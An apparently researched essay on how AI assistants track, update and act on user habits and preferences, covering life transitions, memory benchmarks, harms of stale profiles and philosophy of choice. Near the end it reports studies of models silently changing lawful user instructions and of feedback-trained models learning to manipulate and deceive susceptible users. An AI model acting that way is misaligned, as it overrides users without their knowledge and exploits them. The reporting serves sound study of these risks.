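The UK commuting figures allow a rough estimate of how much more a recent move reveals. Suppose an assistant thinks a user is equally likely to have strong or weak environmental attitudes, as defined in the table, then learns that the user does not drive to work alone. If the user moved a month ago, the chance of strong attitudes rises from 50% to 57%:

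0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 0.40) ≈ 0.57

If the user has lived at the same address for ten years, it rises only to 53%. Behaviour after a move is better evidence, but in this case the assistant would still know very little. Several different behaviours that pointed the same way would be stronger evidence. Cost and distance also limit how people can commute, whatever they believe, so behaviour they can change more freely might reveal more.

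Habits are weakest when life is least settled, so what people do in those months may be temporary. A couple with a newborn may order takeaways every night because they are exhausted. Someone who tries six restaurants in their first month in a new town may be looking for one good one, in which case an assistant that recorded a love of variety would be wrong. A new employee may take the bus only until a parking permit arrives. But if an assistant waits for life to settle, the new behaviour may already be turning automatic, since the window in the 2016 experiment lasted about three months and many people form new habits in about two.

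The habits a person works to restore after a transition probably reveal more about their goals than the habits they drop. If the nurse moves to a new city, tries three noodle shops and settles on one for her Thursday soup, she has shown that she wants it, because nothing there was prompting her to look. If her orders stop, the assistant learns much less. Opening a video app on her first night in the new flat doesn't show the same thing, since she didn't have to look for it.

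## How a system should revise what it has learned when a life changes

The day after a teacher moves house, a user model built over three years still describes the old life. The old records far outnumber the new ones, and none has become false, since the teacher did order noodle soup on all those Thursdays. Searching for relevant records doesn't solve the problem. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to manage outdated memories, points out that a stale memory may still be highly relevant to a request, so a search will return it.

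How much a system should revise depends on how much people change. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. After 17.5% of the experiences that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The share rises to 46% if moves of two points are also counted.

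A system that discarded its model after every such event would usually lose preferences that still held. The figure may not apply to larger upheavals, because these were planned experiences, not bereavements or redundancies. Almost all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Some ratings would also have changed without any event, since people rarely answer the same question identically twice.

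### Letting old evidence fade

The simplest way to keep a user model current is to give older evidence less weight. Suppose each day's evidence keeps 98% of its weight from one day to the next. Evidence that is k days old then has a weight of 0.98^k, and the weights of a long history add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 50. If the person moved n days ago, the new life supplies this share of the total:

share from the new life = 1 − 0.98^n

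Ten days after the move, the share is only about 18%. It reaches 50% after about 34 days and 90% after about 114. By then, many of the new routines will have become automatic, so the model catches up only after the period in which behaviour is most informative.

A model that forgets old data faster reacts sooner to change but is more erratic. If it estimates that the teacher orders soup on 95% of Thursdays, and he misses a single week because of a school concert, the last column of the table shows how the estimate changes.

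| Weight kept each day | New life's share after 10 days | Days until it reaches half | Soup estimate after one missed Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 34 | 82% |
| 90% | 65% | 7 | 45% |

Even at the slower rate, a system loses stable facts that rarely show in behaviour. If someone goes to mass every Christmas Eve, one year's visit will have less than a thousandth of its original weight by the next.

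A system could discount different facts at different rates. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2026) divides a user's profile into attributes such as a job, which change abruptly; routines, which adapt over months; and preferences, which drift slowly. A system should stop relying on an old address at once, but it shouldn't give an allergy less weight over time. Choosing a rate for the soup is harder, because it depends on whether the teacher orders it from taste or habit.

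*ScrapMem* (2026) describes a memory system called MemoryBank that makes text memories harder to retrieve as time passes but strengthens them when it recalls them. If an assistant that worked this way recalled the soup every Thursday to suggest it, its own suggestions could keep the memory strong long after the teacher had lost interest.

### Detecting a change

Fading works the same way every day, whether or not anything has happened. Change-point detection looks for the moment when behaviour begins to follow a new pattern, or regime. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a widely applicable version that keeps a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the current regime began, and updates these probabilities with each new observation.

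Suppose a user has cycled to work on 95% of working days for years. The system assumes a 1 in 250 chance that a new routine begins on any working day, or about one new routine a year. Adams and MacKay used the same rate for share prices.

Each morning, the system first makes a prediction. If the old regime continues, the chance that she doesn't cycle is 5%. If a new regime begins today, the system has no evidence about it yet, so it starts from 50%. The system then compares these predictions with what happens. She doesn't cycle, which was ten times as likely under a new regime. Finally, the system updates the probability that a new regime has begun:

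(0.004 × 0.50) ÷ (0.004 × 0.50 + 0.996 × 0.05) ≈ 0.04

One missed day is therefore weak evidence of a new regime, but the probability of one rises to 37% after a second, 90% after a third and 99% after a fourth. It rises quickly because the system also learns what the new regime is like. After one missed day, it estimates a two-thirds chance of another under that regime. With 98% forgetting, four missed days would lower the forecast that she cycles only from 95% to 88%.

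Four days of flu, or the first four days of a holiday, leave the same record as a new job. Adams and MacKay's method assumes that behaviour before a change gives no information about behaviour after it, so if she comes back after a fortnight away, the system will put the chance that she cycles at about 9%. To save computation, they also suggest discarding possibilities whose combined probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The system would then discard her years of cycling on the sixth missed day.

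*Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method to allow for outliers, which should help with an isolated odd day, but a two-week holiday is harder to tell from a lasting change. Watching more kinds of behaviour may not help either, because a holiday disrupts meals, exercise and travel all at once, just as a move does. A return ticket in the user's email would be better evidence that the change is temporary. It would also make sense to store the user's old patterns of behaviour so that the system can return to them, since people usually come home from holiday.

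### Storing the conditions with each inference

Assistants that write their inferences as sentences can record when and where each one applies. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores every claim about a user with its evidence, scope and status. The status marks a claim as active, as replaced if the user's preference has since changed, or as retracted if the user has told the assistant to drop it. A request for oat milk "for this delivery only" is stored with that limit rather than as a general liking for oat milk.

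For the teacher, such a record might contain the claim "orders noodle soup on Thursdays", the evidence of 13 orders, and the scope "evenings alone at the old flat". When he moves, the assistant can stop applying the record without deleting it. If he goes back to the old flat a year later, the assistant can expect the order to return. The record doesn't show whether he wants the soup, but keeping it lets the assistant easily recover if it was wrong to think his life had changed.

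Keeping old versions also helps a system answer questions about the past. *TEM* (2026) describes a user who moves from Shanghai to Chengdu and then to Suzhou. A system that keeps only the latest address can't answer where the user lived before Chengdu. Existing systems handle this differently. According to *QUMem* (2026), Mem0 adds, updates and deletes entries, while Zep tracks whether each fact is still valid.

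A system needs to record whether a fact may be temporary, as well as its date. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave language models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first hints that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the first kind of statement into the second in its note, and it never made only the opposite change. In a separate test, Mem0 dropped the words "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving only a date.

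The lost wording can affect what an assistant does later. GLM-5.2 acted without checking with the user for 64% of notes containing "works" and 40% of those containing "is working". Other models showed a smaller difference, none, or the reverse, so better notes won't help every assistant. But keeping the user's own words is easy, and a phrase like "until my leg heals" could prevent the kind of false alarm that change-point detection produces.

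### How well assistants keep up

Li and colleagues tested whether language models detect when a user's preference has changed. They simulated six months of conversation for each of 360 users, who mentioned life events without saying how these had changed their preferences. One user, a restaurant owner, at first likes reflective stories when she is upset, but prefers step-by-step plans after a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award. The model has to choose which of five replies suits her now, and one of the wrong replies suits her old preference.

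The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the conversation history, which removed any that a model could answer from the wording alone. A looser filter raised average accuracy by about 12 points.

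All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 points. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had spread their errors evenly. Outdated preferences mislead the models, but most of their errors have other causes, since they also failed on over 70% of questions about preferences that had not changed.

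With the full history, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on 200 of the questions about changed preferences. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, so finding the evidence was not the main obstacle. On these shorter histories, adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%. People found the inference easier, though they had far less to read and chose between short descriptions. When they saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

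A keyword search of the user's history found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, worse than the 22.1% expected from picking at random. A user who talks about becoming a chief executive may never mention how she likes to receive advice, so the conversation doesn't resemble a later question about advice.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with 400 scenarios. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, but its score varied greatly by task. In the first column below, the new remark is about the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the second, the model has to work out that a change in one fact affects another.

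| Task for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Handle an ordinary request correctly | 71% | 55% |
| Reject a question that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |

An assistant may therefore know that something has changed and still go along with a question that assumes it hasn't. However, some of the scenarios reward jumping to conclusions. In one, a user who had settled in Portland mentions dry heat and a scorpion in their boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that they no longer live there, though they could be on holiday. Similarly, the broken leg is a reason to stop cycling for a few months rather than to give it up.

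Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that checks older memories whenever new evidence arrives, including memories about related subjects. It can mark a memory as outdated, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. With the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but it still handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly. The "unknown" label seems particularly useful after a move, when the old default may be wrong and there is no good evidence for a new one.

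Updating too eagerly also causes problems. Xie and colleagues simulated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten users and tested five memory systems every quarter. None was best at both keeping facts that stayed true and replacing facts that changed. A-Mem, which merges new information into existing notes, was best at retaining routines by the end, but its accuracy on newly changed preferences fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the fifth. The accuracy of HippoRAG2, which adds new statements alongside old ones, fell less, from 88% to 63%.

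Frequent behaviour could also crowd out something a user had said only once. One simulated user had shown a preference for in-depth white papers and self-paced webinars in a single email. A system called SimpleMem answered correctly for three quarters. By the fifth checkpoint, accumulated records about workshops and cooking had displaced the email, and the system described only a preference for hands-on learning. A year of soup orders could similarly displace a user's one remark about wanting to cook.

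Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *PERMA*, probably because their simulated users mostly reveal and refine preferences rather than reverse them. Models that read the whole history answered 76–88% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and seven retrieval and memory systems using GPT-4o-mini scored 66–81%. All seven became less accurate as more conversations came after the relevant ones.

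Other tests find similar errors. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that four language models and six memory agents often reused obsolete memories, which the paper's score penalises. HABIT-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, also includes outdated choices among its wrong answers. In *EvalMem* (2026), seven memory systems averaged about 61% on questions about unchanged facts but 47.3% on "roll-back" questions, which apparently involve a return to an earlier state. If so, these systems may find people who resume an old routine especially hard to follow.

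### What outdated profiles do to people

The best-documented harm concerns pregnancy loss. In a 2021 article published by the University of Michigan School of Information, a researcher describes interviews with American women who had recently lost a pregnancy. One said she had no way to report her miscarriage in her pregnancy app, so it kept sending updates comparing her baby's size to a banana. Another kept receiving adverts as if her pregnancy had continued.

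*Sharing, Support-Seeking, and Managing Safety*, a study of 92 people who had experienced pregnancy loss, found that many worked hard to find relevant content and safe places to talk, but struggled to manage what algorithms showed them. The problem can begin before any loss. HuffPost UK's *This Is What It's Like To Be Targeted By Baby Ads* describes Melissa Elliott, whose feeds filled with adverts for baby products soon after she began searching for advice, even though she was bleeding and regularly visiting hospital.

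These accounts show that the harm occurs, but interviews with people who have suffered it can't show how common it is. Part of the cause is that designers didn't plan for loss. An app that counts weeks from a due date will keep counting unless someone builds in a way to stop it. *Internet-Based Information Behavior After Pregnancy Loss* observes that design research on pregnancy has largely left out loss.

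A photo app could make the same mistake with a former partner or a dead parent. If it selects pictures of the people who appear most often, both will rank highly for years. New pictures of them stop arriving, but that also happens when someone moves abroad or becomes camera-shy.

### Resets, controls and corrections

Resetting a feed gives all past evidence zero weight. This can remove baby content in one step, but it also discards everything else the system learned, such as an interest in gardening. The feed then learns from whatever the person does next, so videos of newborns may return if the person pauses on one in distress.

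Topic controls are more selective. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), a study of advertising controls, explains that users can ask to "See less" of an assigned topic but can't remove it completely. When the explanation for an advert is incomplete or wrong, people may guess why it appeared and change the wrong setting. Milli and colleagues note that users of recommender controls have struggled too.

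Deleting a conversation can leave behind the memories drawn from it, and deleting a memory may not be enough if other memories depend on it. *PACMI* gives restaurant suggestions and assumptions about commuting as examples of what an assistant should reconsider when the fact behind them changes.

The evidence is better for telling the assistant what has changed. The added sentence in Li and colleagues' test helped both newer models, though GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong. In Liu and colleagues' interactive test, the seven retrieval and memory systems satisfied a simulated user in 46–55% of tasks with their first reply and in 78–83% after one round of feedback. However, the simulated user knew exactly which preference the assistant had missed, and a real person may not explain it so clearly.

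An assistant may store a fact correctly and still not act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) describes an assistant that stores a user's peanut allergy and later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. Assistants were least likely to act on health and therapy preferences, even when they recalled these about as well as other preferences. Someone who tells an assistant about a miscarriage therefore can't assume that its suggestions will change.

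### Inferring a change or waiting to be told

*Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (2021) argues that advertising systems could recognise a loss themselves. They already identify pregnancies from early searches, and people who have had a miscarriage often search for its symptoms or join support groups. It seems inconsistent for a company to infer that a pregnancy has begun and then claim it can't infer that one has ended. Recognising the loss automatically would spare people having to report it when they are least able to deal with settings menus.

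But the inference can be an intrusion. A person may not have told their family about a pregnancy, an illness or a separation, and a sudden change in the adverts on a shared screen could reveal it. Companies may also use what they infer to hold people's attention. In an article republished by Patient Safety Learning, Christina Inge, who researches the ethics of technology at Harvard, says that once a platform's algorithm detects a possible pregnancy, it starts testing content on the user. She also says that fear is a powerful driver of attention.

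Silent inference will also often be wrong, because few people are going through any given transition at one time. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 users separate from a partner in a given month. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 90 people who had separated and 495 who hadn't, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. Hiding a few adverts for couples' holidays from the people wrongly flagged would do little harm, but sending them advice on divorce could do a lot.

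Waiting for users to report a change avoids these errors, but it leaves the task to them and works only if the service gives them a way to do it. Privacy defaults like Claude's can also keep the change from being saved, so an assistant might remember that someone was choosing a pram but not that they later lost the pregnancy.

A system can also stop using an old inference without recording why. If someone skips every baby advert for two weeks, it could mark their interest in baby products as unknown and show them something else, without deciding whether they had a miscarriage, finished shopping or were buying for a friend. Lu and colleagues do something similar when training their system. Their record of a retracted preference names the topic but omits what the user withdrew. A system that doesn't record the reason can't offer help that depends on it, such as a link to a support group.

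An app can reveal a life change even when it leaves the reason blank. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026) examined the code of the pregnancy app What to Expect, which sends an advertising network a label for the user's current stage, such as trying to conceive or pregnant. After a pregnancy loss, the app sends an empty label, possibly to protect the user. But few other situations seem to produce an empty label, so the blank signals a loss. The app also sends the week of pregnancy, which apparently stops advancing after a loss, so the network can tell approximately when the loss occurred.

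## Whether habit, stated intention or considered judgement should guide the assistant

Even an up-to-date user model can contain a conflict. Suppose an assistant knows that the teacher orders noodle soup every Thursday out of habit, that he says he wants to cook, and that he stands by this when he thinks it over. At seven on Thursday, the assistant still has to choose what to show him. More data won't settle whether his habit, his stated intention or his considered judgement should guide that choice. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since long before AI assistants existed.

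### The case for following behaviour

The teacher spends money when he orders soup, but he can say he would like to cook without giving anything up. Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, argues that economists should discount what heavy drinkers, among others, say about wanting to stop, because people have reasons to say what others approve of. His test is whether a large enough incentive would change the behaviour. If it would, he concludes that the person was able to stop and preferred not to. On this view, someone who says "I should really cook more" may be apologising more than stating a plan.

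A sincere aim need not take priority over an action either. Economists who want to correct self-control problems often argue that a person's present self harms their future self, for instance by overeating. Whitman (2006) argues in *Against the New Paternalism* that the more patient self also harms the present self, for instance by insisting on a diet that makes dinner less enjoyable. An outsider therefore needs a reason to always side with the more patient self.

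Sugden (2018) argues in *The Community of Advantage* that people can want different things at different moments without making a mistake, and can take responsibility for all those wants. In his view, a wide range of opportunities serves them. A delivery service should therefore offer the teacher both soup and groceries and let him pay for whichever he wants at the time.

Whitman and Sugden both object to paternalism, which means interfering with or steering people's choices for their own good without their agreement. An assistant that quietly hid the soup because the teacher once mentioned cooking would be paternalistic even if it had understood him correctly.

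These are good reasons not to act on every stated aim, but they are strongest when the behaviour came from a choice. Caplan's test doesn't show whether it did. In the choice model, a price rise reduced the teacher's habitual orders as much as the accountant's deliberate ones, so a response to incentives can't show that someone prefers what they do.

When people give something up for a stated goal, their behaviour can also support what they say. The pantry owner kept only a few small bags of Doritos in the house, and people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment limited their own future screen time. Anyone who wants to follow behaviour therefore has to decide whether to follow these choices or the habits they restrict.

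### The case for following reflection

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gives a classic reason for favouring considered judgement. People have desires about things, such as a drug, and also desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Three addicts could have the same record of drug use but differ in how they regard their desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he doesn't identify with. A willing addict is content with his craving. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which desire wins.

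The idea applies even if the teacher feels no craving for soup. He wants to follow his plan to cook, but when he sees his sofa at seven o'clock, he orders out of habit. The nurse orders just as automatically but is happy to do so. Someone who accepts Frankfurt's account therefore has a reason to treat the two differently.

Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why the teacher's wish to be moved by his plan should have more authority than a wish for soup. Watson instead distinguished what people judge worth doing from what merely motivates them. This distinction seems a better basis for trusting reflection, because people can give reasons for a judgement and revise it when the reasons turn out to be bad.

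Behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to judge people's wellbeing when their choices are inconsistent, also gives weight to reflection. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a choice as a mistake if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

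Bernheim and Rangel (2009) are more cautious in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They describe each choice by the available options and a "frame", meaning a feature of the situation, such as a default, that affects the choice without changing the options. Their basic rule is:

x is better than y for someone if, in every frame, they never choose y when x is available

When the teacher plans his week on Sunday, he chooses to cook on Thursday, but at seven on Thursday he chooses soup. The rule ranks neither cooking nor soup above the other. If an economist discards one of the choices, the remaining choice determines which option counts as better for him. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, but the teacher knows what the soup is and what it costs.

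### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) think this difficulty is general. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that behavioural welfare economists treat a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell distorts what the inner agent wants, so economists try to "purify" people's choices until consistent preferences emerge. Infante and colleagues see no psychological basis for believing such an agent exists.

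They illustrate this with a cafeteria example borrowed from Thaler and Sunstein. Suppose a customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. Even with unlimited powers of reasoning and all the relevant information, including the health effects and the layout's influence on him, he may still simply feel more like cake when he sees it first. He has made no error of reasoning, so correcting his errors would not reveal a purified preference that is independent of the layout.

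Hausman replied in *On the Econ within* (2016) that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They need only hold that corrected preferences are better evidence of what benefits someone than uncorrected ones. Bernheim's *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) defends an approach that doesn't require people to have consistent hidden preferences. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake when the person misunderstood the options. If the accountant wrongly believes that the soup is low in salt, an assistant can give her orders less weight as evidence of what she wants, without any theory of her true self.

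Both replies seem right, but they don't help much with the teacher, who hasn't misunderstood anything. The criticism also applies to the choice model, which can lead an assistant to subtract the habit and treat what is left as what he really wants. What is left may also depend on the time of day and the layout of the menu.

Saying that someone endorses a goal assumes less than saying he has an inner rational agent, because it concerns a single aim. An assistant can check whether the teacher's answer about cooking is the same on Sunday, before dinner on Thursday and after that dinner. If it is, it matters little that he has no inner rational agent. If his answer changes each time, he may not yet have a settled view.

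### When the considered judgement is the mistake

Suppose a woman resolves every Sunday to eat nothing after midday on weekdays. She has thought about it, means it, and has told her assistant. By nine each evening she feels faint and eats some toast, then feels ashamed. She is better off for eating it. An assistant that put her endorsed goal first would stop suggesting dinner and congratulate her on any evening she went hungry.

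Arpaly (2000) describes a gentler case in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment*. Emily, a chemistry student, believes she should finish her doctorate, but she grows restless and unhappy and wants to leave. Arpaly argues that these feelings may be responses to good reasons that Emily missed when deliberating. If so, leaving would be more rational than following her considered judgement. The woman's hunger is likewise evidence of something she left out of her plan, perhaps because she was full from a large Sunday lunch when she made it.

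How people judge their own self-control also depends on when they look back. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found that people tended to regret recent indulgences, but with more distance tended to regret having chosen work over pleasure. An assistant that asks someone to reflect the next morning may therefore get a different answer from one that asks years later. The later answer can be wrong too, because it is easy to wish for more pleasure in the past once money is no longer a worry.

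Reflection can also undervalue a comforting routine. A widower who reads the newspaper at the same café every morning might tell his assistant, when it asks about his goals, that he wastes his mornings and should learn Italian. He might not mention that going to the café gets him out of bed, or that the owner would call if he didn't show up, because he has never had to do without either.

Heintzelman and King's *Routines and Meaning in Life* (2019) found that people reported more meaning in life when they were engaged in routines. The correlation doesn't show that the routines provided the meaning. Still, an assistant that replaced the widower's morning routine with Italian lessons could take away a source of meaning that neither he nor the assistant had considered.

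A defender of reflection can answer that neither person has reflected well enough. If the woman vividly imagined how she would feel at nine o'clock, she wouldn't endorse the diet, and if the widower spent a month without the café, he would want it back. This may well be true, but the assistant would then be following its own forecast of what each person would conclude if they knew more, rather than a conclusion they had reached. Its opinions about food or idleness could easily affect that forecast.

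### Leaving the conflict to the person

An assistant could also help people settle the conflict themselves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish nudges, which steer behaviour, from boosts, which improve people's ability to make their own decisions. A nudge might move soup to the bottom of the teacher's menu, while a boost might teach him to plan what he will do when he gets home on Thursday. The boost works only if he cooperates, so he can refuse it, and he keeps the skill if he stops using the app.

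An assistant could also point out to the teacher that he has ordered soup on all 13 Thursdays since he said he wanted to cook, ask what he makes of that, and then make either choice easy. He knows how tired he is on Thursdays and will have to live with the result. Infante and colleagues' criticism also supports this approach, although they did not apply it to assistants. If the teacher has no hidden preference to uncover, his decision may create the answer, so nobody else could find it for him.

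But the assistant can't avoid influencing the outcome. It has to list some option first, and the cafeteria customer would take that one. Staying out of the conflict also tends to favour the habit, because the habit will continue unless something interrupts it. The teacher could choose a default in advance, but then his Sunday self would be deciding for his Thursday self, which is what Whitman questions.

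Reflection also takes time and effort. A nurse coming home from a late shift may want dinner without a conversation about her values. Respecting her judgement includes respecting her decision not to reflect, so an assistant guided by considered judgement needs some rule for when an interruption is worthwhile.

### Preferences that the assistant helps to create

An assistant can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI system does. A system that tries to satisfy the person can then succeed either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want.

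Suppose a delivery app can either leave the teacher to cook or spend several months promoting soup to him, after which he would love soup. The table gives invented ratings out of 10.

| Whose preferences do the rating | He cooks | He eats soup |
|---|---|---|
| His present ones | 6 | 4 |
| The ones he would have after the promotion | 2 | 9 |

If the app leaves him alone, he keeps his present preferences and rates his evenings at 6. If it promotes soup, he comes to rate them at 9. An app that maximised his eventual satisfaction would therefore promote soup against his present wishes, and he would later approve.

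Judging both options by his present preferences would prevent this, since 6 is more than 4. But suppose he now rates cookery lessons at 3 and a free evening at 4, and would rate the lessons at 9 after a month of them. The same rule would stop the app from recommending the lessons, and so would a rule requiring them to rate higher than the free evening under both his present and his later preferences.

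Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could produce such influence. Language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with the others. These were older models in an artificial setting, but the result shows that normal behaviour with most users doesn't rule out manipulation of a few.

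Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that AI could undermine people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, and reports that this potential appears to be increasing. The accompanying paper, *Who's in Charge?*, found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. It also found that users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so user approval is a poor way to detect the problem.

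*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. People construct their preferences from their values and circumstances, and a ranking of options leaves out much of what they care about. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

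Pharmacists follow professional standards about what to sell, when to warn and what to keep private, rather than trying to maximise customers' satisfaction or deduce their life goals. Comparable standards could forbid an assistant from exploiting the teacher's habits to sell more soup, whatever the teacher has come to want. This would be an advantage where preferences are easy to manipulate.

However, part of an assistant's role is to find out what someone wants, so its standards can't entirely avoid the teacher's conflict. The standards also depend on who writes them, and a delivery company may think its assistant's purpose is to promote regular orders.

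Later papers develop the proposal. Negotiating every standard would take a lot of time and effort, so *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems use less demanding rules of thumb to approximate what the affected parties would agree to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for richer models of values that separate lasting values from passing preferences, and for aligning institutions as well as AI systems. Zhi-Xuan co-wrote both papers, so they extend the idea more than they independently test it. A model that separated the teacher's values from his passing preferences would help, but it would still need evidence to tell them apart.

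### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. If someone asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices, because the person probably wants the whole program to work. If Claude disagrees with how they want to fix the bug, it can voice its concerns but should then do it their way.

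Askell and colleagues take a view of reliance close to Frankfurt's. They accept forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. By the same reasoning, Claude could order the nurse's soup every week, but the teacher's remark about cooking would give it a reason to hesitate.

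The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing, which could justify concern about the woman's diet even though she endorses it. But it warns against paternalism, moralising and assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values, as well as their specific instructions. The new version includes guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. It also makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand,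 choose and act for themselves.

In a passage of its revised Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should still consider how they might respond to more information or time to think. For example, it can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have already made. This seems a sensible compromise, because the model can use its prediction as a reason to speak up but not to overrule the user.

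The companies largely agree that a model should look beyond the literal request, raise concerns openly and leave people to run their own lives, but they differ in how much they trust the model's judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result.

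OpenAI and Anthropic differ in the same way on emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section in October 2025 that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It placed this section at the "root" level, which no user or developer can override. Anthropic lets Claude provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic's approach gives Claude more room to account for differences between people, but also to misjudge those differences.

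If the teacher types "order my usual", both sets of principles support ordering the soup, perhaps with a mention of his plan to cook. They give less guidance to an agent that reorders groceries and meals without a new request. Neither "endorse on reflection" nor "human agency" determines how many Thursdays without comment from him should outweigh one remark about cooking. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the revised Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

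Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested whether 15 models changed lawful business instructions, such as drafting agreed payment terms, without telling the user. Of the 145 instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 changed 42.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 changed 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%.

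The gap between the two Claude models and the rest was widest in areas such as law, human resources and healthcare, where a document can affect people other than the user. Claude may sometimes have been protecting those people, as the constitution also asks. That could justify objecting, but it hardly justifies making a change without telling users, since they can't disagree with a change they don't know about. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

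## When to follow a habit, ask, or help the person change it

At seven on Thursday, the teacher's assistant can act on its guess about what he wants, ask him, or do nothing. Microsoft researchers studied the same choice in the 1990s, for software that had to guess when people wanted help. Their method also suits habits if the assistant estimates the right probability.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

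*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that monitored people using the spreadsheet program Excel. From signs such as long searches through menus, sudden pauses and undone commands, it estimated what a user was trying to do and how likely they were to welcome help. It offered help when that likelihood passed a threshold that users could adjust with a "volume control". In 1997, Microsoft released a simpler descendant, the Office Assistant, best known as an animated paperclip. Microsoft left out the rule for when to offer help unasked, so complaints about the paperclip are not evidence against that rule.

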